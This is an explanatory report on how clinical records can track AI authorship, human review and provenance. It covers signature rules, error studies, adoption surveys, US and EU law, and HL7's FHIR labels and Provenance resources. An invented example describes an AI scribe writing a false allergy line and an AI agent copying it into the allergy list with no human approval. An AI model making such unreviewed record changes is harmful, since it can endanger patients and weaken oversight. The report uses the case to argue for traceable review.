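# Recording AI Authorship and Human Verification in Clinical and Institutional Records

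## What authorship and signature mean in a record

A clinical record is a hospital or practice's written account of a patient's care, including visit notes, test results, lists of medicines and allergies, letters and messages. Readers have usually assumed that the person named at the bottom of a note wrote it. AI systems now draft many of these documents, and police forces, courts and government offices also use AI for official papers. Recording AI authorship and human verification means keeping track of which words an AI system wrote, what source material it used, and which person checked and approved the result.

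### What a record is for

*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) lists four purposes of a visit note, roughly in the order in which they arose. The note helps the doctor remember what they found and how they reasoned. It lets colleagues follow that reasoning. It supports bills and serves as evidence in lawsuits. Now that many patients can read their own notes, it also helps them understand their care.

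Records matter largely because they are used to justify payment and as evidence. Palmetto GBA, a company that handles claims for Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, repeats a common adage in its guidance *Evaluation and Management Services* (2020): "If it isn't documented, it hasn't been done." Chen and colleagues add the converse, that nobody should carry over into a note something that did not happen. Auditors and judges cannot watch the consultation, so they rely on the note, just as a prosecutor who did not see an arrest relies on the police report.

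Because these readers were absent, they have to judge how far to trust each statement. That depends on who wrote it, what it was based on, who checked it and who answers for it. A pharmacist who reads "no known allergies" sees the same words whether a nurse asked the patient that morning or someone copied them from an admission two years ago, but can rely on them much more in the first case.

### Author, signer, verification, attestation

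The author is the person or system that composed all or part of a record. The signer is the person who approves the record and takes responsibility for it. AI output remains a draft until a person approves it. Verification means checking the record's statements against evidence, such as a recording, a laboratory result or the patient's own answer. An attestation is the signer's statement of what they did or checked.

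Signing and verifying are easy to confuse because a signature leaves a name and a date, while careful checking may leave no trace. Official wording sometimes treats them as the same thing. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements*, a fact sheet from the agency that runs Medicare, tells doctors who rely on a medical student's entry to "review and verify (sign and date)" it. CMS has since clarified that text transcribed by AI also needs a clinician's signature, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

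Attestations leave a similar gap. CGS, another Medicare claims contractor, offers doctors a sample statement for supporting a signature. The doctor declares that the entry reflects "signatures/notations that I made" while treating the patient, and that the information is "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge". The wording suits a doctor who wrote the note. But the doctor doesn't have to state what they compared the note with, so a doctor who skimmed it and one who replayed a recording of the whole consultation could both sign in good faith.

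The signature settles who answers for the text. Physicians Practice's *9 ways to keep your AI scribe out of trouble* (2026) states that the physician who signs is responsible for every word, whether a person or a model drafted it.

### Shared authorship before AI

Dictation split the work of writing a note among several contributors. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned the speech into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and counted the differences between it and the note at every stage.

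| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists made most of the corrections. The doctors' review roughly halved the share of notes with a serious error, but some errors remained after both reviews. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", and the words were still missing from the signed note. In another case, the software reduced a dictated list of four allergies to one.

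A human scribe is a second person in the room who types for the doctor. The Joint Commission's *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes*, guidance from the body that accredits many US hospitals, lists among the risks that scribes work under the doctor's log-in and that doctors fail to verify what scribes enter. When they share a log-in, the audit log, the system's time-stamped list of who opened, changed or signed a record, records the scribe's typing as the doctor's. Under the Joint Commission's guidance, a scribe without authority to submit orders, such as prescriptions, leaves them pending, and a certified or licensed person verifies them before activating them. For notes, Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* calls for the treating clinician's signature and date on whatever the scribe wrote.

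Senior doctors also sign notes that students write. Under the Ohio Academy of Family Physicians' *Student Documentation EHRs*, the teaching physician must personally perform or repeat the physical examination and medical decision-making, and may then verify the student's text instead of rewriting it. Because the signer has examined the same patient, they have good grounds for signing. The same guidance allows doctors to sign notes by nurses, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and other team members, though the signer may have seen less of the events those notes describe.

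Copying is probably the most widespread of these practices. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of the text (50.1%) was duplicate, and 45.9% of the duplicate text came from a different author. Shared templates account for some of that, though the method also misses paraphrased text. Steinkamp and colleagues mostly blame the software, which requires a new document for every visit and every author, making copying the main way to keep old but important facts visible. Copying also spreads mistakes, until there are too many copies to correct.

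*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at one intensive care unit. In residents' notes, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the residents typed or dictated the remaining 16%. A reviewer checked 173 of these notes by hand and found text from another author in 46% of them. In 10%, the whole physical examination section came from another author. Copied text contained at least one error in 86% of the notes. That last figure rests on a single reviewer and includes many omissions, such as an antibiotic order missing from the plan, but even a much lower rate would be concerning.

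Grattan and colleagues could measure this because Epic, the leading US hospital record system, classifies every character in a note by where it came from. The software was already storing provenance, meaning structured information on who or what made a record and from which inputs. The share of text typed by hand was hardly higher in outpatient notes. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that direct typing accounted for 29.4% of the average note's text in 2018, before AI scribes were in use.

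### Three ways AI enters a record

AI may draft a text that a person then signs. One example is an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A microphone captures the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript that separates the speakers. A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word, then writes a note from the transcript, sometimes with material from the existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, which then goes into the record, often still by copy and paste.

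An AI scribe differs from dictation software in two ways. First, a dictating doctor chose the content and the software only had to get the words right, whereas an AI scribe also selects what belongs in the note. Chen and colleagues worry that doctors will delegate the thinking as well as the typing. Second, there is usually no longer a transcriptionist. As evidence that human review works, O'Kane and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that clinically significant errors in dictated notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, but most of that fall came before the doctor opened the text.

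AI may instead suggest a single item, which a person accepts or rejects, often with a click. Billing codes are the usual example. The software proposes a code for the visit and someone confirms it. Unless the system keeps the suggestion, a later reader cannot tell an accepted code from one the doctor chose unaided. AI can also suggest clinical judgements in this way. In a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs) by Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, 9% of the current users who described their use got help from the scribe with decisions such as possible diagnoses.

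AI may also write to the record without a person approving the entry, which then has an author but no signer. An AI agent, a system that takes actions itself rather than only suggesting text, could read a signed note and update the patient's medication list from it. Ordinary software has long filled in parts of notes automatically. In every note that Grattan and colleagues reviewed by hand, a template had pulled in recent laboratory results without anyone typing them. Unlike a template, which copies values from known fields, an agent has to interpret prose and can misread it. This is the least established of the three uses. O'Kane and colleagues still list the automatic entry of imaging findings into dental charts as a future development.

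The same product can fit more than one of these descriptions, depending on how a clinic sets it up. An AI-written reply to a patient's message is a draft if a nurse edits and sends it, and an unapproved entry if the system sends it without human review.

### How many doctors use AI scribes

Published figures range from 14% to 73%, largely because the surveys count different things. The highest comes from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals collected between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 73% used AI scribes, 45% used AI suggestions for billing codes, and 42% used AI-generated messages to patients. A hospital is counted as using a tool even if only a few of its doctors use it, and Richwine and colleagues do not report whether a person approves each output.

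Asking doctors gives lower numbers. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 28% of US physicians said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The survey's often-repeated figure of 81% is a looser measure that combines the 72% who use at least one AI tool of any kind with the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers.

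Some institutions are far above that average. At the University of California, San Francisco, 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), and no technical mechanism there ensures that a physician has read the note before signing it.

British estimates of how many GPs use AI scribes differ. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using them, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, reported 14%. Derksen and colleagues' sample was younger and more male than the profession, but weighting raised their estimate to 43%, so that skew probably does not explain the gap. Differences in how the two surveys recruited GPs may explain it. Another 23% of Derksen and colleagues' respondents had used a scribe and stopped, so 63% of that sample had tried one.

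### An invented example

The following case is invented. During a consultation about a cough, a patient mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. The doctor hears this and the microphone picks it up, but the AI scribe's 400-word draft includes the line "no known allergies". The doctor opens the draft and signs it 40 seconds later. To read all of it in that time, she would have had to read ten words a second. That evening a second AI system, an agent that keeps the structured parts of the record up to date, copies the allergy line from the signed note into the patient's allergy list without anyone approving the entry.

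The AI scribe wrote the false allergy line, and the doctor signed it. Her signature shows that she approved the note at a certain time, not that she verified the line. She plainly did not verify it, since it contradicts what the patient told her. The agent wrote the entry in the allergy list, and no one signed that entry. The agent's only source was the note, so it repeated the error as though the doctor's signature proved the line was correct.

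Some months later another doctor, about to prescribe an antibiotic for the same patient, checks the allergy list and then, to be safe, the note. The two agree because both come from one faulty draft, though they look like independent confirmations. The recording of the consultation would expose the error, if the clinic has kept it.

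## Deciding which records need an AI label

In the penicillin example, an AI label on the allergy entry would have given the second doctor a reason to ask the patient again. An AI label is a mark, readable by people or machines, showing that AI produced or changed some content. Before a clinic can use one, it has to decide what counts as AI involvement, whether to distinguish degrees of involvement, and how much text each label covers. The law leaves most of these decisions to clinics and their software suppliers, because the main statutes deal with what patients and the public learn about AI and barely address patient charts.

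### What counts as AI involvement

Some spell-checkers use AI, and so does modern dictation software. If every such tool counted, nearly every record would need a label.

*AI Transparency on FHIR* gives the widest definition of AI. It is a draft guide from HL7, the organisation that maintains the most common standards for exchanging health data. FHIR is HL7's standard for sharing that data as small structured units called resources, such as one laboratory result or one allergy. The guide defines AI as any program logic that handles health data and could change how much later users should trust that data. This includes software that summarises notes, interprets scans or picks out medical terms in a text. Read literally, the definition could also cover a fixed rule that converts units, which few people would call AI. The system that produced the data is responsible for declaring AI involvement,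 so two suppliers who interpret the definition differently could label the same kind of entry differently.

The EU's rule is narrower. Article 50 of its AI Act requires a mark on some AI text, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to text where the software materially changed the meaning, style or intent of what a person supplied. Correcting grammar does not meet that test, and the Commission also exempts translations and transcripts of conversations. Summaries need a mark. An AI scribe's transcript is therefore exempt, but the note it writes from that transcript needs a mark.

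On the most natural reading of the two texts, common uses fall as follows.

| Use of software | EU machine-readable mark | HL7 label |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Exempt | Only if it could affect confidence in the data |
| Dictation | Exempt | Separate dictation code, outside the guide |
| Translation | Exempt | Yes |
| AI scribe's note | Yes | Yes |
| Suggested billing code | Probably exempt, as a very short output | Yes |

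The EU exemptions suit ordinary office text better than medicine. When speech recognition dropped "as needed" from a dictated oxycodone prescription, it changed the meaning without summarising anything, and a mistranslated discharge letter could do as much harm. A better test for labelling clinical records is whether the software could have changed a fact that someone will later rely on. Under this test, most spell-checking would not need a label, but a checker that swaps one drug name for another would.

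### Whether to grade the involvement

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a sentence that AI tidied from a note that AI wrote entirely. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a participant in the HL7 project, proposes a scale instead. AI-authored data comes entirely from AI. AI-recommended data begins as an AI suggestion that a person approves. AI-assisted data has a person as its main author, with some help from AI.

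The scale works for simple cases. An allergy entry that an agent writes unprompted is AI-authored, and a billing code that a doctor accepts is AI-recommended. An AI scribe's note is harder to classify. The AI composed every sentence, which suggests "authored", but the doctor approved the result, which suggests "recommended". If she rewrites half of it, she may be the main author, which would make the note "assisted". Two doctors who make identical edits could reasonably choose different grades.

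The share of text that AI wrote is a poor guide to what matters in a note, even though software could calculate it from the kind of provenance data Epic already stores and choose a label automatically. For example, "No known allergies" is three words in a 400-word note. A doctor who rewrote the other 397 could truthfully call the note AI-assisted, but the AI would still have written the allergy line, which could harm the patient if it were wrong.

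The scale also mixes up who composed the content with who approved it. HL7 tried to record both in the version it put to a ballot in January 2026. Because the basic label did not show whether a clinician had reviewed the output, HL7 added three experimental codes, including one for AI content that a clinician had "reviewed and asserted". HL7 removed all three after the ballot without giving a reason in its change log. It may have done so because of cases like the allergy example, where a hospital system would probably have applied the "reviewed" code as soon as the doctor signed, making the false line look safer than it did without any code.

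cognovis' *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), a specification for software in German medical practices, still uses graded codes, with separate ones for AI-generated, AI-assisted, human-reviewed and human-approved content. A system could attach two of these, one for origin and one for checking, which would avoid part of the problem. Someone would still have to decide where "assisted" ends and "generated" begins. A plain label for AI involvement, with a separate entry for who checked what, requires fewer such judgements.

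### Document, section or statement

In the current HL7 draft, a label on a resource means that AI produced or changed at least part of it. A reader who sees the label on a care plan cannot tell whether AI wrote the whole plan or a single line, so HL7 also allows labels on individual elements, such as the coded diagnosis in a laboratory report. The resource still keeps its own label.

Two German practices with about ten doctors between them already use the HL7 guide. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), notes from a developer meeting that August, describes how Malte Sussdorff of cognovis is designing their screens. An "AI assisted" tag will appear beside each field that AI has touched, and clicking it will open the details. This design suits allergies and medicines, which have their own fields.

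Free text is harder to label. If a doctor changes half a sentence in an AI draft, it isn't obvious whether that sentence should keep its label. Labelling by section is a workable compromise because it can at least separate an AI-drafted history from examination findings the doctor typed.

Labelling whole documents is the easiest option to build and the least informative. Copying makes the labels even less informative, because one AI-drafted paragraph could put a label on every later note that repeats it. If 950 of a clinic's 1,000 notes end up labelled, a doctor who wants to concentrate on checking AI text can rule out only 50. She will soon stop noticing the label, even on the few notes that no person ever checked.

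Labels still have some use for software even when nearly every record has one. Researchers could exclude labelled data when they train new models, as *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* suggests. A hospital could also use labels to narrow a search for records that a faulty model affected, though it would need further details to know which model wrote what.

HL7 moved towards labelling everything during 2026. A July draft left labels optional because they "may have adverse effects" in some uses, but by November HL7 had made them mandatory. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, had argued at the August meeting that without a label, software must look up the detailed provenance of every record to learn whether AI was involved. This is a good reason to store a label on every affected record, but a weaker reason to display them all to a busy doctor.

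### What the law required in December 2026

The HL7 guide is a voluntary standard, and HL7 has not yet formally published it. Binding duties come from statutes, most of which protect people outside the clinic's staff.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed", a phrase the act does not define.

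AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (August 2026) still listed it as existing law. The act does not appear to cover a visit note written for the chart, but it leaves unclear whether such a note becomes a communication to the patient once the patient can read it online.

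The same analysis describes a newer California bill, AB 1979, which was still before the state Senate in July 2026. The bill would require clinics to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care, but it would not prohibit automated documentation that involves no professional judgement. AI scribes would be hard to classify under this distinction, because choosing what belongs in a note is partly a clinical judgement.

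The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they review every record created with it to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use AI, even when they have reviewed the record. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

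The Texas rule does not require a label in the record, and it does not specify a method of disclosure, as the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out. It covers AI scribes that suggest diagnoses but may not cover those that only write up the conversation. A second Texas statute, House Bill 149, requires healthcare providers to inform patients about AI use, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

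Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026. Twenty-nine of them became law, across 20 states. Disclaimers for people who interact with AI were a common theme.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties concern written text. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies or public bodies that supply an AI system under their own name, to put a machine-readable mark in the text it generates. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use AI in their work, to disclose visibly that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A breach of either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

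Only the marking duty's date changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave extra time to systems already on the market before 2 August. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives their deadline as 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission approved them in July, before the translations were ready, and its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted.

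Article 50(2) requires the supplier of an AI scribe sold in Europe to mark the generated notes. The European Commission exempts some strictly technical documents that never leave a company, but that exemption is unlikely to apply to clinical notes because patients and other hospitals read them. The article has no exception for text that a person has reviewed. It also doesn't require the clinic to keep the mark, and a mark stored in the original file's metadata would be lost when the text is copied and pasted into the record.

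The visible disclosure required by Article 50(4) rarely applies to clinical records, because the Commission does not treat professional correspondence or an organisation's internal texts as published. An AI-written article about diet and heart disease on a hospital's public website would count as published.

### Whether review removes the need for a label

A California clinic can drop its disclaimer once a licensed provider has reviewed the message. Article 50(4) makes a similar exception for published text if a person or organisation also takes editorial responsibility. Under the HL7 guide, a resource keeps its AI label even after a clinician has checked it.

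There is a reasonable case for dropping the disclaimer. Patients mostly want to know whether a clinician takes responsibility for the message. If a nurse has read and corrected it, a banner saying that AI wrote it could suggest that nobody reviewed it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to review messages, and it reserves disclaimers for the messages that most need a warning. HL7's July draft reflects part of this reasoning, noting that readers may be able to rely on human-verified output with less scrutiny.

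The case for leaving off an AI label after human review depends on the quality of that review. Doctors who reviewed dictated notes missed some serious errors, and California does not define how carefully a provider must read. The European Commission sets a higher standard for published text, requiring people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine its substance and at least check the facts. Cursory approval does not count, and any substantive change by AI after sign-off cancels the exception. A Californian clinic can apply the same standard before it drops a disclaimer.

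The argument for a permanent label is that checking a text does not change where it came from. If a hospital discovers next year that a model tends to leave out allergies, it will need to find both the notes doctors reviewed and those they didn't, because the reviewers may have missed the same fault. A later reader also needs to know the origin of two matching entries before treating them as independent. The drawback is that a very large share of records would carry the label.

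A clinic can avoid much of the conflict by separating the label it stores from the notice a patient sees. AB 3030 does not prevent a clinic from dropping the disclaimer and keeping the HL7 label in its data. Deciding what to show clinicians is harder. The case for a visible label is strongest for single fields where an error could cause serious harm, such as allergies and medicines, with a separate note of whether anyone checked them.

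Suppose the clinic in the penicillin example also sends the patient an AI-written summary of the visit that says "no known allergies", and the doctor approves it as quickly as she signed the note. If the clinic treats her approval as review, it sends the summary without a disclaimer. The patient, who knows she is allergic, then sees an error that her doctor appears to have endorsed. With a disclaimer, the patient would know that AI wrote the summary and whom to call about it. By the Commission's standard, the doctor's approval would not count as review because she did not check the facts. Under AB 3030, whether it counts depends on what "read and reviewed" means, and the clinic may have no evidence that the doctor read the summary at all.

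The HL7 label would stay on both the note and the allergy entry. Months later, the second doctor would see that AI was involved in each, so their agreement would reassure her less. But she could not tell from the labels alone that the agent had copied one from the other. If every other entry on the screen carried the same label, she might not notice the labels on these two.

The agent's allergy entry is the only part of this record that no person approved, yet the law requires the least labeling for it. AB 3030 does not apply because the entry is not a message to a patient. The EU marking duty may not apply either, since the Commission exempts very short outputs and some internal software that only extracts and structures data. Of the rules described here, only HL7's voluntary guide clearly calls for a label on the entry.

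## Writing AI involvement into a health record

The second doctor in the penicillin example could not tell from an AI label alone that an agent had copied the allergy entry from the note. Under HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a system can record this in a Provenance resource stored alongside the label. The resource is a small record of which AI system produced an entry and when, what material it used, and who reviewed the entry. Anyone who follows the guide must include the label, but the Provenance resource is optional.

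### Whether version 1.0.0 is out

HL7 had not formally published version 1.0.0 of the guide by early December 2026, as far as its own pages show. By November, HL7's public working copy had the heading "1.0.0 - STU 1", but the same page carries a notice that the guide "is not an authorized publication". STU stands for "standard for trial use", the stage at which HL7 invites developers to build products on a specification that may still change.

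Other evidence also suggests that the guide had not reached STU 1. In April, HL7's *Package Versions*, the list from which developers download the guide, held only two uploads, both of the ballot version, dated 9 and 10 December 2025. At Health Samurai's August developer meeting, the editors were still aiming for STU 1 and had not ruled out another ballot. The group works almost entirely unpaid. HL7's blog, *The Standard* (2026), had announced no release by 2 December, though it may not cover every guide.

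A clinic buying software should therefore ask what a supplier means by "supports version 1.0.0". The supplier may have built to the ballot version, which did not make the label compulsory.

### The older standards underneath

The guide reuses W3C PROV, a general method for describing where digital things come from. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published it in 2013. PROV has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity is something that happens, such as writing or editing. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for the activity. In the penicillin example, the signed note and the new allergy entry are entities, updating the allergy list is the activity, and the AI system that made the update is the agent. PROV's "agent" is broader than "AI agent" because it also covers doctors and hospitals.

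*AI use Transparency in Healthcare* explains that FHIR's Provenance resource derives from PROV. Each Provenance resource describes one activity, including what came out (the `target`), what went in (each `entity`) and who or what took part (each `agent`). A laboratory could use one to record which analyser produced a result, with no AI involved. HL7's guide only specifies how to fill in the resource's existing fields when AI takes part.

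HL7 also separated authors from signers long before AI scribes. Its Clinical Document Architecture (CDA) is an older format for whole documents, such as discharge summaries. A CDA header names one or more authors, and an author can be a device. A separate field, the legal authenticator, names the person who takes legal responsibility for the document. Another, the authenticator, names someone who attests to its accuracy without that legal authority, such as a resident. Another field names the person who typed up a dictation. A CDA document could name an AI scribe as author and the doctor as legal authenticator. But if the software fills both fields from the doctor's log-in, they won't distinguish the AI's role from the doctor's.

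### The compulsory label

Every FHIR resource can begin with a section called `meta`, which holds information about the resource itself. The AI label goes in the part of this section named `meta.security`. It is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The agent's entry in the penicillin example would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AllergyIntolerance",
  "id": "allergy-1",
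  "meta": {
    "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ]
  },
  "code": { "text": "No known allergies" },
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/p1" }
}
```

This fragment and those below are shortened. Real ones need a few more fields, and each code comes with an address that identifies the list it belongs to.

Information about AI involvement fits in a security label because computer security includes protecting the integrity of data, which for HL7 covers reliability, trustworthiness and provenance. HL7's integrity vocabulary already included the AIAST code. According to Health Samurai, the editors considered FHIR's general-purpose `meta.tag` field but rejected it because receiving software would then have had to look in two places.

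The main advantage of `meta.security` is that it is in the same place in every resource, so a program can check an allergy, a care plan or a laboratory result in the same way, without a second request to the server. The guide requires the system that creates an entry to add the label, and the system that receives the entry to be able to recognise the code. A hospital's software could therefore meet the requirement without showing doctors the label.

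Software can also use the label to exclude AI content. HL7 gives the example of a tool that recommends medicines and might need to exclude AI-influenced data. But if an AI scribe had correctly recorded the penicillin allergy, a tool that ignored labelled entries would miss it. Excluding the false "no allergies" entry would be safer, but only if the tool treats the resulting gap as "unknown" and not as "no allergies". For a drug check, it would usually be better to keep allergies recorded by AI and treat AI-written statements that there are none as unconfirmed.

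The label doesn't name the AI system, and the allergy entry has no good place for that name. FHIR R4, the version the guide is built on, has fields for who recorded an allergy and who asserted it, but both accept only people. HL7's editors had the same problem with their sample record of a coma score, where the performer field cannot hold a device, so they used an extension (an optional extra field). A programmer who just wants to fill the "recorder" field might enter the doctor who signed the note, which would give the entry the wrong author despite its AI label.

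### Labels on single fields

Sometimes AI contributes only part of a resource. Suppose a nurse had opened the allergy entry herself and the agent had filled in only the allergy. The system could then label that field as well:

```json
"meta": {
  "security": [ { "code": "AIAST" },
                { "code": "PROCESSINLINELABEL" } ]
},
"code": {
  "extension": [ {
    "url": "extension-inline-sec-label",
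    "valueCoding": { "code": "AIAST" }
  } ],
  "text": "No known allergies"
}
```

The second code at the top alerts receiving software to labels further down. The extension marks the field that AI wrote. Both come from an earlier HL7 privacy guide, which uses them to mark sensitive parts of a record.

HL7's main example is a laboratory report in which AI wrote only the conclusion. A receiving system could discard the conclusion and keep the measurements, but only if it can process field labels. A system that reads just the top of the resource will treat the whole report as AI-influenced, which at least errs on the side of caution. A smaller problem is that HL7 names the alerting code inconsistently. It is PROCESSINLINE in the November requirements but PROCESSINLINELABEL in the description of the example in HL7's July list of the guide's contents. Software that compares codes letter by letter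 will treat these as different codes, even though people will recognize them as the same.

### The optional Provenance resource

A system can use a Provenance resource to record what the label leaves out, but the resource requires only some of these details. The table applies the rules in HL7's ballot version to the penicillin example.

| Detail | Field | Penicillin example | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
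| What the AI produced or changed | `target` | The allergy entry | Yes |
| When the AI acted | `occurred` | That evening | No |
| When the system recorded this | `recorded` | A second later | Yes |
| That AI was involved | `reason` | AIAST | Yes |
| Which AI system | `agent` | The list-keeping agent | Yes |
| Who reviewed the output | `agent` | Nobody | No |
| What the AI worked from | `entity` | The signed note | No |
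| The AI's instructions | `entity` | The agent's prompt | No |
| A description of the model | `entity` | The supplier's model card | No |

Written out, the Provenance resource for the false allergy entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [ { "reference": "AllergyIntolerance/allergy-1" } ],
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-11-03T19:42:00Z",
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T19:42:01Z",
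  "reason": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "AIAST" } ] } ],
  "agent": [ {
    "type": { "coding": [ { "code": "author" } ] },
    "who": { "reference": "Device/list-agent" }
  } ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/visit-note" } },
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/agent-prompt" } },
    { "role": "derivation",
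      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/model-card" } }
  ]
}
```

The second doctor needed the `source` line, which shows that the allergy entry came from the visit note and has no independent basis.

Nobody reviewed this entry, so the fragment lists no reviewer. For the visit note, the system would create another Provenance resource, with the AI scribe as author and the doctor as a second participant:

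```json
{ "type": { "coding": [ { "code": "verifier" } ] },
  "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/dr-a" } }
```

HL7's worked examples use the code "verifier" for the human reviewer. That code is too strong for a doctor who signed after 40 seconds. FHIR's list of roles also includes "legal", for a person who accepts legal responsibility for the content, much like the legal authenticator in CDA. A system that records only that someone clicked "sign" would be more accurate if it used "legal" and kept "verifier" for a documented check.

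The `who` line for the AI points to a Device resource. FHIR uses Device for software as well as for physical equipment:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Device",
  "id": "list-agent",
  "type": { "coding": [ { "code": "Artificial-Intelligence" } ] },
  "manufacturer": "Example Software Ltd",
  "version": [ { "value": "2.4.1" } ]
}
```

A model card is a document, usually from the developer, that describes a model's purpose, training data and limits. The guide supports two formats, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. CHAI (2026) publicised the guide's use of its card in January. Because a model card describes the model in general, the card in the allergy example would be the same for every entry the agent wrote, whether the entry was correct or not.

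The prompt includes standing instructions, such as "update the allergy list from the latest signed note", and whatever the user or the software adds for the case. An instruction like that would explain the false entry better than any model card, since an agent following it would trust a signed note over the patient's history. A system can store a prompt inside the Provenance resource or as a separate document. HL7 notes that only a separate document is directly searchable, which matters if one faulty prompt has affected thousands of entries. Prompts may also contain patient details, so the clinic has to protect them like the rest of the record.

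The list of inputs is harder to get right. HL7 distinguishes Provenance from the audit log using the example of an AI system that searches a patient's full history before an appointment. The log can show everything the AI searched, while Provenance lists only what the AI selected as relevant and used. But a language model cannot always reliably report which parts of its input affected its output. The software can list with certainty every document it gave the model, although that list may include documents that did not affect the output.

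### Retrieving the history of an entry

To find out where the allergy entry came from, the second doctor's software would ask the server for Provenance resources that point to it:

```
GET /Provenance?target=AllergyIntolerance/allergy-1&reason=AIAST
```

The first condition selects Provenance for this entry, and the second limits the results to AI activity. In the example, the server returns the Provenance resource above. The software can then follow the `source` reference to the visit note and run the same query on the note to find that its author is the AI scribe. After two queries, the software could tell the doctor that the allergy entry and the note share one AI-written source, so she would know to ask the patient.

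The second condition may not work on every server. `reason` is not one of the standard search terms for Provenance in FHIR R4, and HL7's July contents list includes no new search term for it. A server that doesn't recognise the term may ignore it and return every Provenance record for the entry, including those of human edits. It is safer for the software to check the `reason` field of each result itself.

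If the query returns nothing, AI may still have written the entry. A system can fully comply with the guide by adding the label without creating a Provenance resource. The Provenance may also exist on the server where the entry originated but not on the one that received a copy, or the person asking may not have permission to see it. HL7 therefore forbids receiving systems from treating missing Provenance as a sign that AI wasn't involved, and directs them to the label.

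A missing label is better evidence that no AI was involved, but only for data from systems that follow the guide. The guide has no method for detecting undeclared AI text. An unlabelled allergy entry from a hospital that has never adopted the guide could have come from a nurse or an AI agent, so software that displays "no AI involved" whenever it finds no label may be wrong.

### What changed after the ballot

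HL7 put the guide to a member ballot around the turn of 2026. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a December blog post, also announced a testing track at HL7's January connectathon, where developers check whether their systems can exchange data.

In the ballot text, HL7 let developers choose between the label and Provenance. The November version requires the label in every case. John Moehrke had argued for this requirement, and Health Samurai reports that by August almost all responses in the project's online discussion supported him. Moehrke argued that few systems would also need to search for Provenance, because software that does so is "probably a special case anyway".

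There is a good practical argument for this choice. A label takes up a few dozen characters, whereas full Provenance can involve several more resources for every entry, and the ballot text warned that the most detailed recording might not be justified once a model is past its early use. The weakness is that a supplier can now comply by adding only the label.

The meaning of the label also changed. In the ballot version, a label on a resource meant that AI had influenced all of it, but now it means that AI influenced at least part of it. Field labels could previously be used without AIAST at the top of the resource, and now they require it. Old and new data can carry the same code with slightly different meanings, so a hospital that tested the ballot version should record when it switched.

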